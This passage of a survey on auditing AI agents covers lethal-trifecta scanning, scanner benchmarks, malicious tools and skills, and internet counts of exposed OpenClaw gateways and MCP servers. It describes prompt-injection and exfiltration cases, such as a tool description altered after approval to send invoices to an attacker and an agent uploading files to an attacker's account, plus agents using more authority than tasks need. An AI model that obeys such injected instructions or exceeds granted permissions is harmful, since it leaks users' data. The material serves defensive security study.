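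Software can search for these combinations, as OpenClaw's paired rules do for open chats and command tools. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, released a scanner that draws a graph of possible tool sequences. It marks how far the agent can trust each tool's content, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out, and scores the dangerous paths. A scanner can find the trifecta by labelling each tool once and checking whether all three labels occur. This takes far less work than considering every possible set of tools, which the group argues a proper analysis must do and which for 20 tools means more than a million sets. Labelling the tools correctly is harder. In Zhao and Hou's census, a language model's first analysis marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but the researchers confirmed only 1,062 of them when they ran the tools.

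Dangerous combinations can also span several agents. The mail assistant may have no access to payroll but be able to write to a folder that a payroll agent reads. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such links from permissions alone. It arranges the firm's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart, and assigns a distance to each pair of actions on different resources:

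d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole firm at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. Two ordinary resources in different departments are 0.5 apart, and two in the same department are 0.125 apart. When one agent can write something that another reads, or the two can exchange messages, the method takes the largest distance between their relevant permissions. If that distance reaches a threshold the firm has chosen, the method draws a link and counts the second agent's powers as part of the first agent's reach. Parisel presents this as a screening measure, since a link doesn't prove that any data flows along it. The method also needs a map of the whole firm, which no single agent's configuration contains.

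Willison advises removing one of the three abilities, usually the ability to send data out. In later posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", he praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI rolled out in June 2026, because it restricts outgoing requests by fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. An audit can easily check that sort of setting, but data can still leak through a restricted channel. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. The security firm Prompt Armor showed that an attacker could give the agent the key to their own Anthropic account and have it upload the user's files there.

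Better models also weaken the argument. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, which checks actions automatically instead of asking a person to review each one. Willison was still worried about attacks in which the agent follows ordinary-looking set-up instructions and a malicious software package steals data. Even so, an attack can be much more likely to succeed against one agent than against another with identical tools, depending on the model. A trifecta finding therefore shows that a route for an attack exists, but not how likely the attack is to work.

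### Instructions that do not bind the model

An operator might add "never email anyone outside the firm" to the assistant's standing instructions. The instruction appears among the settings, but no software enforces it. The model processes it along with the rest of its input and may follow it, misapply it, or follow a contrary instruction in an email instead. An audit can confirm that the instruction is there, but that is much weaker evidence that the assistant won't email outsiders than the lack of a send tool would be.

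*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies a closely related fault, where an agent chooses a powerful tool although a weaker one would do. The settings don't reveal this fault because the operator has permitted both tools. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege*, 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tests an added "security principle", which instructs the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up.

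The best reply to this argument is that instructions like this have some effect. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, a least-privilege instruction helped only a little once tool calls had begun to fail. In the paper's own experiment, labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that had the problem at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Combining the privilege labels with an instruction worked even better.

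An audit rule that flags a missing instruction has some justification. But how much a given instruction helps depends on the model and on what goes wrong during the task, so measuring it takes an experiment.

### Changes after approval

Microsoft's invoice agent also shows how an approved tool can become malicious. The firm using the agent has connected it to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. A developer of that server releases an update that keeps the tool's name and summary but adds an instruction to the description that the model reads. The agent is now instructed to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its request. If the software doesn't require new approval, the change takes effect at once. When an analyst asks a routine question, the analyst gets a normal answer, but the invoice summary goes to the attacker. An audit that read only the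 firm's own settings would find them unchanged.

Tools change often, mostly for ordinary reasons. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed, later versions modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Public records do little to help auditors sort these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers in an MCP registry and found that the registry records each server's description, package and address but not its tool definitions, so it doesn't show when what a tool does has changed.

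Operators can audit again, but they have to choose what to recheck. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured changes in a registry over 89 days and concluded that choosing which servers to recheck based on their past changes misses too many new ones. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text approved, so that any edit cancels the approval, and also checking every server. This would have caught the altered description in Microsoft's example.

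A configuration audit would not catch a remote server that keeps its description but starts returning different answers. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by calling each tool with fixed inputs and comparing the answers with a recorded set. In a simulated swap of servers across 16 tasks, this cut the share of corrupted results among the calls checked from 6.3% to 1.7%, but 9 tasks were still affected, down from 15. The same check would also have rejected three of seven real changes to public tools, and nobody had established whether those changes were harmful. In another case, a tool's answer changed because of the computer doing the measuring, although the server had not changed.

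Hosted models raise the same problem, and operators usually can't inspect them. Noyan notes that a provider can update a model and change its behaviour without the customer's knowledge. The default that applies when a setting is omitted can also change. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, so a settings file that didn't mention approvals could produce different behaviour from one day to the next.

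### Self-audits on a compromised machine

In a self-audit, the audit program, the files it reads and the report it writes are usually all on the computer being audited. An intruder with the operator's rights could replace the audit command with one that prints a clean report, restore the original settings while the audit runs, or suppress important findings. Invariant Labs' scanner also runs on the user's machine. Its standard command fetches the latest version, which helps if someone has tampered with an old copy, but the new copy still relies on files and an operating system that the intruder may control.

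A clean audit report from a machine that may be compromised provides very little assurance. A critical finding is still worth acting on, since an intruder has little reason to fake one. This difference matters most after a suspected break-in, when an anxious owner is likely to run the audit.

Self-audits can still help prevent break-ins, since an audit on an uncompromised machine can find an open gateway before an intruder uses it. After a suspected break-in, the operator can do better than a self-audit by probing the gateway from another computer and comparing the settings with a copy saved elsewhere.

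### Three kinds of fault

These arguments divide faults into three groups by what an auditor needs to find them. An auditor with accurate knowledge of the software can find some from the settings alone. Others also require context, such as the task or a token's real permissions. The rest can be found only by observing how the agent behaves.

| Fault | Where it shows | What else the auditor needs |
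|---|---|---|
| Gateway on a network without a password | Settings | Nothing |
| Sandbox options present but sandbox off | Settings | Nothing |
| Package without a fixed version | Settings | Nothing |
| Permission that the task doesn't need | Settings and context | A description of the task |
| Token with excessive rights | Settings and context | Records from the system that issued it |
| Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel in one agent | Settings and context | A correct label for each tool |
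| Two agents that together reach payroll | Settings and context | Both agents' permissions and what they share |
| Tool description altered since approval | Settings and context | A copy of the approved text |
| Model obeys an instruction in an email | Behaviour | Injection tests or logs |
| Model picks a powerful tool when a weaker one would do | Behaviour | Tests or logs of tool calls |
| Remote tool gives false answers under an unchanged description | Behaviour | Test inputs with known answers |

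Checking an agent's final output isn't enough to find the behavioural faults. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines an "excess-authority" error as an action that goes beyond what the task reasonably needed, even if the result is correct. If the mail assistant reads the whole payroll folder while producing a correct invoice spreadsheet, only a record of its steps will reveal the error.

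A fault doesn't necessarily belong in the behavioural group just because a scanner missed it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a set of deliberately vulnerable servers, and its static analysis missed all seven written in JavaScript. Running them in a sandbox exposed every one. But some of the faults in that set, such as code that executes whatever text it receives, are visible in the source, so a better static analyser might have caught them.

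Operators can also move a fault from one group to another. If the small firm replaces its written instruction about outside email with an enforced list of permitted recipients, an auditor can read the list instead of testing whether the model follows the instruction.

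## Tests of scanners on labelled cases

An auditor who has a description of the task can try to work out which permissions the agent doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues measured how well automated methods do this in the configuration part of their CatchBench benchmark. They collected 1,187 configurations from six sources. Each configuration pairs a task or role with a list of capabilities, which are the tools and permissions the agent declares. Every capability is labelled as needed or excess, and a good method flags the excess ones and no others.

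### Flagging everything as the score to beat

The configurations declare 6,734 capabilities, of which 2,893 are excess. The benchmark's rule scanner applies five word-matching rules. One compares the verbs in the task with the level of access, so it flags a write permission if the task only mentions reading. Another compares subjects, so it flags a calendar tool for a task about invoices. The other three search for words associated with a particular danger that the task never mentions. The scanner flags a capability if any of the five rules does. Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which capabilities each task needed, and counted the rest as flagged.

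| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every capability | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| Excess functionality (subjects) | 0.538 | 0.796 | 0.642 |
| Excess permissions (verbs) | 0.504 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Unrequested high-impact actions | 0.633 | 0.148 | 0.240 |
| Sensitive access | 0.763 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.811 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| All five rules combined | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.654 |
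| Language model as judge | 0.594 | 0.839 | 0.695 |

The precision figures follow from the other two columns. Flagging everything has a recall of 1, so F1 = 2P / (1 + P), and therefore

P = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.601 / 1.399 = 0.43

This is simply the share of capabilities that are excess. For the combined scanner, with recall R,

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.654 × 0.910 / (1.820 − 0.654) = 0.51

At these rates, the scanner flags roughly 5,150 of the 6,734 capabilities, including about 2,520 of the 3,841 that the tasks need, so about half of its findings are wrong. An operator who removed everything it flagged would take away about two thirds of the capabilities the agents need.

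The three narrow rules are right more often but find very little because, according to Zhao and colleagues, each covers only a small part of the problem. A rule for "risky permissions", which isn't among the five, has a precision of 0.418, and a capability it flags is no more likely to be excess than one picked at random.

Llama-3.3-70B does better than the scanner, but four in ten of its findings were wrong. On the 1,182 configurations that both judged, the model's F1 was 0.695 and the scanner's was 0.648, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.021 to 0.074. Llama-3.3-70B is the benchmark's only independent judge for configurations, but it is well behind current models, and a stronger judge might do better. On another CatchBench task, naming the step at which a failed run went wrong, it was right 33% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 45% of the time.

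### Four ways of labelling

These scores depend on how someone decided that a capability was excess, and CatchBench uses four methods.

Three of the sources are public configurations: CrewAI agents, n8n workflows and MCP servers. Two language models from different vendors judged whether each capability was needed, and the benchmark counts a capability as excess only if both judged it unneeded. Their agreement was moderate for CrewAI and n8n (Cohen's kappa of 0.49 and 0.52) and higher for MCP servers (0.67).

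In InjecAgent, a set of test cases for prompt injection, the tool that the user's request calls for counts as needed, and the tools that the attacker wants to use count as excess. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, a capability counts as excess if the agent declared it but didn't use it in one recorded run. This is only a proxy, since the agent may need that capability in another run. For the last source, Zhao and colleagues wrote 56 configurations themselves and added excess capabilities.

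| Source | Configurations | Excess share | F1, flag everything | F1, scanner | F1, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 298 | 24% | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 219 | 8% | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | 144 | 49% | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent | 340 | 60% | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | 130 | 40% | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Written for the benchmark | 56 | 62% | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

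A flaw in the InjecAgent source undermines its excellent scores. In all 340 configurations, the needed tool comes first in the list and the excess ones follow. A rule that keeps the first capability and flags the rest, without reading any names, therefore finds all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues treat this source as a check on how the corpus was built, not as evidence about the methods. On CrewAI, where order shouldn't matter much, the scanner scores 0.448, barely better than the same rule's 0.446.

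On SWE-agent, no method beats flagging everything. On MCP servers, the result depends on a single server with 622 capabilities. The benchmark's software couldn't match the judge's reply for that server to the declared names. Leaving out the replies it couldn't match puts the judge 0.104 ahead of flagging everything, but counting them as "nothing flagged" cuts the lead to 0.008. An earlier version of the benchmark counted them that way, which led to the conclusion that the judge was no better than the rules. The methods have a real advantage only on CrewAI and n8n, the two sources where the labelling models agreed least.

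CatchBench also shows how much higher a model can score when it is tested against labels it helped make. On 656 configurations, the two models that made the labels scored an F1 of 0.824 and 0.955, while the independent judge scored 0.703. Part of the gap arises because a capability counts as excess only if both labelling models flagged it, so neither can miss one. A vendor that labelled its test cases with the same model it sells as an auditor would get a similarly inflated score.

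### Alerts that people checked by hand

Another way to test a scanner is to run it on real software and have people check its alerts. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and made more than 37,000 of them testable at runtime. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Results were also inconsistent between scanners.

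A warning that applies to nearly every server is little help in choosing between them, even if it is accurate. When 96.89% of servers are flagged, Bayes' rule implies that a flag can raise the probability that a server is dangerous by a factor of at most 1 / 0.9689, or about 1.03. If half of all servers were dangerous, the probability that a flagged server was dangerous would be at most 52%. The number or severity of the alerts might still help distinguish dangerous servers from safe ones.

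Even when most alerts are false, most flagged servers can have a real fault. If each alert had an independent 40% chance of being true, a server with four alerts would have at least one real fault 87% of the time, but somebody would have to check the four alerts to find it. Software can do some of this checking by attacking the server. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) generates and tests exploits in about 15 minutes per server on average, which is slow for a scanner but costs little compared with paying an expert.

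Kapner and colleagues reported a much lower rate of problems in code repositories, largely because they counted fewer kinds of problem. They found problems in 409 of 2,660 assembled setups (15.4%). Of these 409, 260 had an MCP server whose package had no fixed version, 67 approved broad commands in advance, and 101 contained a skill that did so. Some setups fell into more than one group.

Their scanner began with 31 candidate rules, which flagged 25.5% of the setups. Keeping only six of the rules cut this to 18.9%. Correcting the misread `find` permission and reviewing doubtful cases in context lowered it only to 17.9%, so a headline rate like this depends mostly on which rules the researchers keep. The security figure is lower still because three of the six rules concern missing fields and formatting.

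Kapner and colleagues checked the findings with a second program, which confirmed 8,435 (98.7%) of the 8,547 on which it reached a verdict. This figure measures agreement between two programs by the same team, not precision, and the programs also agreed on the `find` error. One author reviewed the results by hand and matched the final labels 93.3% of the time. For the disputed cases, which a language model had decided, the match fell to 70.7%, with a kappa of only 0.23.

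An experimental rule that looked across files did worse. It searched for credentials that could leak to the network and flagged six repositories, all wrongly. Five used a key normally, with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the rule misclassified code that counts tokens as access to a credential.

Nobody reviewed the setups that had no findings, so the study has no figure for recall. The true share of setups with a security exposure could be well above 15.4%.

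### Agent Audit on its developers' benchmark

The scanner in *Agent Audit* has much better numbers, on a test that its own developers built. The test has 22 samples with 42 known faults. Some reproduce published vulnerabilities, some copy patterns from real agent code, and some are attacks through MCP configuration. The scanner found 40 of the faults and raised 6 false alarms, for a precision of 87% and a recall of 95%. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 faults without any false alarms. (Bandit's reported hits and misses add up to 37 faults instead of 42, so its recall is either 26% or 30%.)

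The comparison supports the modest claim that scanners built for ordinary code miss many faults specific to agents. For instance, Semgrep found none of the 10 faults in MCP configurations, while *Agent Audit* found them all. However, all six of *Agent Audit*'s false alarms came from its MCP configuration rules, so its precision on configuration was 10 out of 16, or 63%.

Precision also falls as the cases get further from those the developers prepared. It was 98.5% on synthetic test files and 87% on the 22 samples. On OpenClaw, where plugins have wide privileges by design, only about one finding in ten remained after an automatic review. Operators of other agents will often have made deliberate choices too, and a rule can't detect that a choice was deliberate.

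### Malicious tools and skills

Some audits also scan the code of plugins and skills, as OpenClaw's does with the `--deep` option. These scans have to find malicious code that its author wants to hide.

For *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had language models write malicious tools covering 13 behaviours, such as stealing credentials or encrypting the files that hold an agent's memory. An automatic verifier checked that each tool worked and differed enough from earlier ones, and a successful tool cost between one and about three cents. The researchers produced 1,300 of these tools, hid malicious functions inside 5,727 real tools, and kept 4,846 real tools as a harmless comparison group. They tested agent-specific scanners from Cisco, Tencent and Ant Group, along with conventional malware and code scanners. The scanners had high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

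An older test had a similar result. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner from Invariant Labs caught 4, all of which had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions.

Two later studies tested Cisco's skill scanner. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught most malicious skills but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, while in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) it flagged almost nothing.

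| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Word-frequency classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

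The studies tested different skills and used different scanner settings. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used a separate set of skills to choose how many alerts count as a detection, whereas *MaliciousSkillBench* ran the scanner in a local mode with fixed settings. It isn't clear how much each difference affected the results.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, so flagging all 140 would give an F1 of 0.73. Cisco's scanner scored 0.79 by default but 0.72 with its optional language model turned on, slightly worse than flagging everything. The model used in this test was small, with 8 billion parameters. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on that test a flagged skill was more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one.

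A test set that is more than half malicious also makes precision look far higher than it would be in a marketplace. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 skills are malicious (an invented figure). At the rates in the first row, Cisco's scanner would flag 91 of these and 5,445 harmless skills, so 1.6% of its flags would be right. At its *MaliciousSkillBench* rates, it would flag two or three malicious skills and 109 harmless ones, so 2.2% of its flags would be right. The second version would give users far fewer flags to review, but each flag would be only slightly more likely to be right.

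Nobody knows the correct label for every skill on a real marketplace, but researchers can still measure how often scanners agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 entries from OpenClaw's skill marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the entries, but all three flagged only 468. Any two scanners agreed about as often as they would by chance. *Context Matters* (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

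Scanners look for different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that they are wrong. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal, a malware checking service, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace had ruled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. For skills that the marketplace had ruled only "suspicious", SkillSpector was the main source of warnings. Most flags are of this weaker kind. In *After the Party* (2026), a scanner that uses a language model flagged 22,862 listings as suspicious and one as malicious. On a reference set that the researchers built, it caught about 61% of the cases it should have flagged.

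For an operator, this means that whether a skill passes depends heavily on which scanner the marketplace happens to use.

### Agents that nobody registered

A scanner can only examine the agents that somebody points it at. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether software can find agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Their program, Agent Detector, combines several signs, such as a connection to a known model provider and a command line started by the same process.

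The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, in five runs. Three of the workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same programs as the agents but connected to an ordinary service instead of a model. With a standard user's rights, Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. With administrator rights, it found 11 agents. Two simpler rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin, because the twins behave exactly like agents.

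The detector's precision and recall of 1.00 overstate how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. The test included only 12 agents, so the 95% interval for recall extends down to 0.74, and two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing it fail on the same cases. They scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, although the detector is meant to run once an hour.

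Whether this kind of search finds an agent depends heavily on timing. When an agent connected to its model only intermittently, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random times (38%). In separate trials, the detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

If a configuration audit omits an agent from its inventory, its measured recall doesn't fall, because that agent's faults are never counted. A firm could fix every finding on its approved assistants and still miss an employee's home-made script that has access to the same invoices.

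### From correct findings to harm

These studies all applied the correctness test, and none tracked which scanned agents later lost data or did damage.

CatchBench comes closest to having the necessary data, since it also contains 1,162 recorded runs, many of which failed. But those runs come from different agents than the ones in the configuration set. Only the SWE-agent configurations have their own runs, and all 130 of those configurations have at least one excess capability, so there is no group without excess capabilities to compare them with.

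CatchBench also labels each capability by whether the task needs it, regardless of how much damage it could do. The mail assistant's task needs all three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, so an auditor with a perfect score would flag none of them. F1 gives every capability the same weight, so an unneeded calendar tool counts as much as an unneeded command line. A rule with a recall of 1% might still be worth running if that 1% included most of the serious cases, but the scores don't show whether it does.

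A scanner with poor precision could still predict which agents come to harm. A crude scanner might mostly flag agents with many tools. If such agents come to harm more often, its totals would predict harm even if half of its findings were wrong.

Testing directly whether audit findings predict harm would require a record of deployed agents' settings and of what happened to them afterwards. If 3% of agents with clean reports and 6% of those with findings suffered a leak within a year, a study would need about 750 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. CatchBench already has nearly that many configurations in total, so the lack of any record of what happened to the agents is a bigger obstacle than their number.

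## Internet scans of exposed agents

Internet scans cover far more deployed agents than any labelled test set, and operators don't have to take part. A scan shows which agents strangers can reach, but usually not what a stranger could do after connecting. Published counts often don't distinguish between the two.

### How an outside scan works

A scanner identifies the software on a server by its fingerprint, a distinctive feature of the server's response. OpenClaw's control panel is a web page titled "OpenClaw Control". The software was renamed twice in January 2026, so older copies are titled "Clawdbot Control" or "Moltbot Control". *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the scan-data company Hunt.io, found 17,590 instances by searching for these titles. Hunt.io also matched response headers, page contents and encryption certificates, which helps when an operator has changed the title.

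Results also depend on which ports (numbered entry points on a computer) the scanner tries. Of the instances Hunt.io found, 47% used OpenClaw's default port, 18789, and 49% used the two standard web ports. A scan of the default port alone would have missed about half.

MCP servers have no control panel for a scanner to recognise, so it has to identify them through their protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) took candidate servers from two security search engines, sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP session, and kept only those that gave a valid reply.

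Scanners can often guess the OpenClaw version too, because each release of its panel loads script files with different names. Anyone can read these names in the page without logging in.

An outside scan tests whether a connection gets through, while a configuration audit reads the setting that is supposed to control this, so the two can disagree. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes owners who wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere and put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to software on the same computer. The gateway stays set to loopback, the safest value, but every visitor appears to be local because the proxy runs on the same computer. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, traced the consequence in the source code and found that strangers who came through such a proxy could skip the login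 until a fix on 26 January 2026. An audit could warn that this might happen, but the proxy has its own configuration file, which OpenClaw's settings need not mention.

An audit can also make the opposite error, because it will flag a gateway that listens on the network without a password even if a firewall blocks every connection from outside the office.

### Counts of exposed OpenClaw agents

Published counts of exposed agents for 2026 range from about 900 to 500,000. The lowest comes from a University of Hong Kong (HKU) security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*. Censys, which scans the whole internet, gives an early count in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security from outside, released its first figures on 9 February (SiliconANGLE, 2026; Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed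 OpenClaw Instances*). Constantinescu (2026) reported a much higher figure from the same company in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*.

Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks got the largest number from a live Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat. A week later, CyberDesserts published another count from Censys data, with the exact query, in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The newest figure is in ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios story about Censys data.

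| Date (2026) | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably January | HKU | 900+ | Gateways with no login |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels with either of the two older titles |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,590 | Control panels with any of the three titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | 30,000+ | Distinct instances on the default port, added up over daily scans |
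| 9 February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | 135,000+ | Instances, from SecurityScorecard's later count |
| 24 March | VentureBeat | About 500,000 | Unclear, as the article gives no query |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances that Censys identified as OpenClaw, on four ports |
| 13 October | ClawBeat | 54,000+ | Control panels |

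Some of the spread is real growth. Censys recorded a rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. But much of the spread comes from differences in what each source counted. One address can host several instances. Cruz's total includes agents that had gone offline by the end of the period. The January Censys query left out the title "OpenClaw Control", which accounted for 9% of the panels that Hunt.io found a few days later.

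The count probably rose to 135,000 largely because the scan was still finding existing instances, although SecurityScorecard attributes the increase to new users. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says the first 40,000 came from only 24 hours of scanning, and Constantinescu describes 135,000 as a sharp rise from counts reported the same day. New users are a less likely explanation for a count that more than tripled so quickly.

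Maor's figure of 500,000 exposed agents is the least credible. Maor gave 230,000 for the week before, and a week after the 500,000 figure, CyberDesserts found only about an eighth as many in the same company's data. Seven out of eight exposed agents are unlikely to have disappeared in a week, so the two searches must have counted different things, and only one of them can be repeated.

CyberDesserts compared its own count from the end of March with SecurityScorecard's February count of 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53%. However, CyberDesserts' query covered only four ports, and nearly all the matches were on the default one. If 47% of instances still used that port, as in Hunt.io's February data, a search of all ports would have found about 133,000, so the port limit alone could explain the decline.

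### How many a stranger could use

Most of these counts include agents that a stranger can find but not control. According to Censys, most of the instances it saw required a token before a visitor could view or do anything. The protection depends on how hard the token is to guess, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a". An outside scanner can't tell weak tokens from strong ones without trying to guess them, and doing that on someone else's computer is an attack.

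Only the HKU figure directly counts open access. The alert used the name Clawdbot, so it probably dates from about the time when a gateway with no password or token configured let everyone in, as Fogel and Cohen found. OpenClaw's developers removed that option on 26 January. Old copies kept running, though, and Cruz saw the number of Moltbot instances keep growing after the name change.

SecurityScorecard also estimated how many instances had exploitable flaws, but its percentages are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could run commands on 12,812 instances. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the addresses if each vulnerable instance had a separate address. SecurityScorecard's page lists 35.4% as vulnerable. Its dashboard updates every 15 minutes, which may explain part of the difference.

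Hunt.io reported more than 17,500 instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, but it had counted pages with a matching title without excluding patched instances. It also described the flaw as an unprotected page for exporting passwords, which doesn't match the official record. Its count is reasonable evidence of how many panels were visible, but not of how many were vulnerable.

### Tool servers

The MCP standard lets a server ask for a login but doesn't require one. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (December 2025) reported that Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the internet with no authorisation controls.

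Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counts many more visible servers, with 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses by 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys started scanning only on 24 April, so much of this increase may come from finding servers that were already online. It asked each server to list its tools but never used any of them. About 90 servers offered tools with names such as `run_command`. One server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" appeared to be leaking production passwords, but Censys judged it most likely a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks.

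Many of the other servers are probably open on purpose. Censys found 69 named "weather" and 388 services for news and media, and a public weather server without a login may do no harm. Lack of authentication is a fault only if the server's tools or data need protection.

This helps explain why two measurements of insecure MCP servers differ so much. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found authentication deficiencies in 380 (92%). In May, Microsoft reported that 15% of remote MCP servers allowed unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and operations. The 92% figure covers any weakness in authentication, on servers found through public directories, code repositories and scan databases. Microsoft's figure comes from its cloud security product and covers only severe cases, such as access to ticketing systems, HR systems and private code. It is closer to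 a measure of exploitable access, although Microsoft doesn't state how many servers it examined or how it decided which data was sensitive.

Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 servers in one scan, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) were missing.

Microsoft also describes an unsafe default in Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines. Mage AI's official installation package for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, put the control page on the internet with no login. Anyone who opened the page could run shell commands with what were effectively administrator rights over the whole cluster. Attackers exploited this before Mage AI turned authentication on by default. An audit that checked only for changes from the default settings would have passed the installation.

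Two other products that Microsoft examined, kagent and AutoGen Studio, also came without a login but weren't on the internet by default, so they became dangerous only if someone exposed them. A rule about open access and powerful tools, like OpenClaw's, is good at catching these cases.

### How often attackers try

In January 2026, Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot that imitated an OpenClaw gateway, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Some senders tried prompt injection. More sophisticated ones ignored the model and sent commands directly to the gateway, asking for its configuration, chat history and connected devices. Others requested an old version of the protocol to get around recent fixes. Only seven addresses sent traffic, and one accounted for 67% of it, so the honeypot may have recorded only a handful of attackers. Some of the commands could not have worked on OpenClaw and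 seem to have been written for another product.

Later observations vary widely. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses scanning port 18789 in data from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so not all of this scanning was aimed at OpenClaw. *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) reported much less activity at a decoy dashboard, with 42 events from eight sources on 24 May, all of them generic low-severity probes. Another daily report from the same decoy recorded six. The decoy imitated a login page at ordinary web addresses, which a scan of port 18789 would not find.

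Attackers look for tool servers even on machines that don't run them. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web server that ran no AI software. The server had received correct MCP opening messages from 49 addresses. Other requests were for files where coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor keep their settings and passwords.

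Operators can therefore expect strangers to find an open gateway soon after it goes online, but none of these studies measured how often they get in. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances (1.4% of its 40,214) to earlier breach activity, but those breaches may not have come through OpenClaw and may have happened before it was installed. Microsoft attributes more than half of the successful attacks on cloud workloads in its data, including AI applications, to misconfiguration. It doesn't report how many workloads had the same faults and came to no harm, so its data doesn't show how much a misconfiguration raises the risk.

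### Flaws behind correct settings

A gateway on loopback should be safe from strangers. CVE-2026-25253 broke that assumption. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes the attack, which the security company demonstrated in full:

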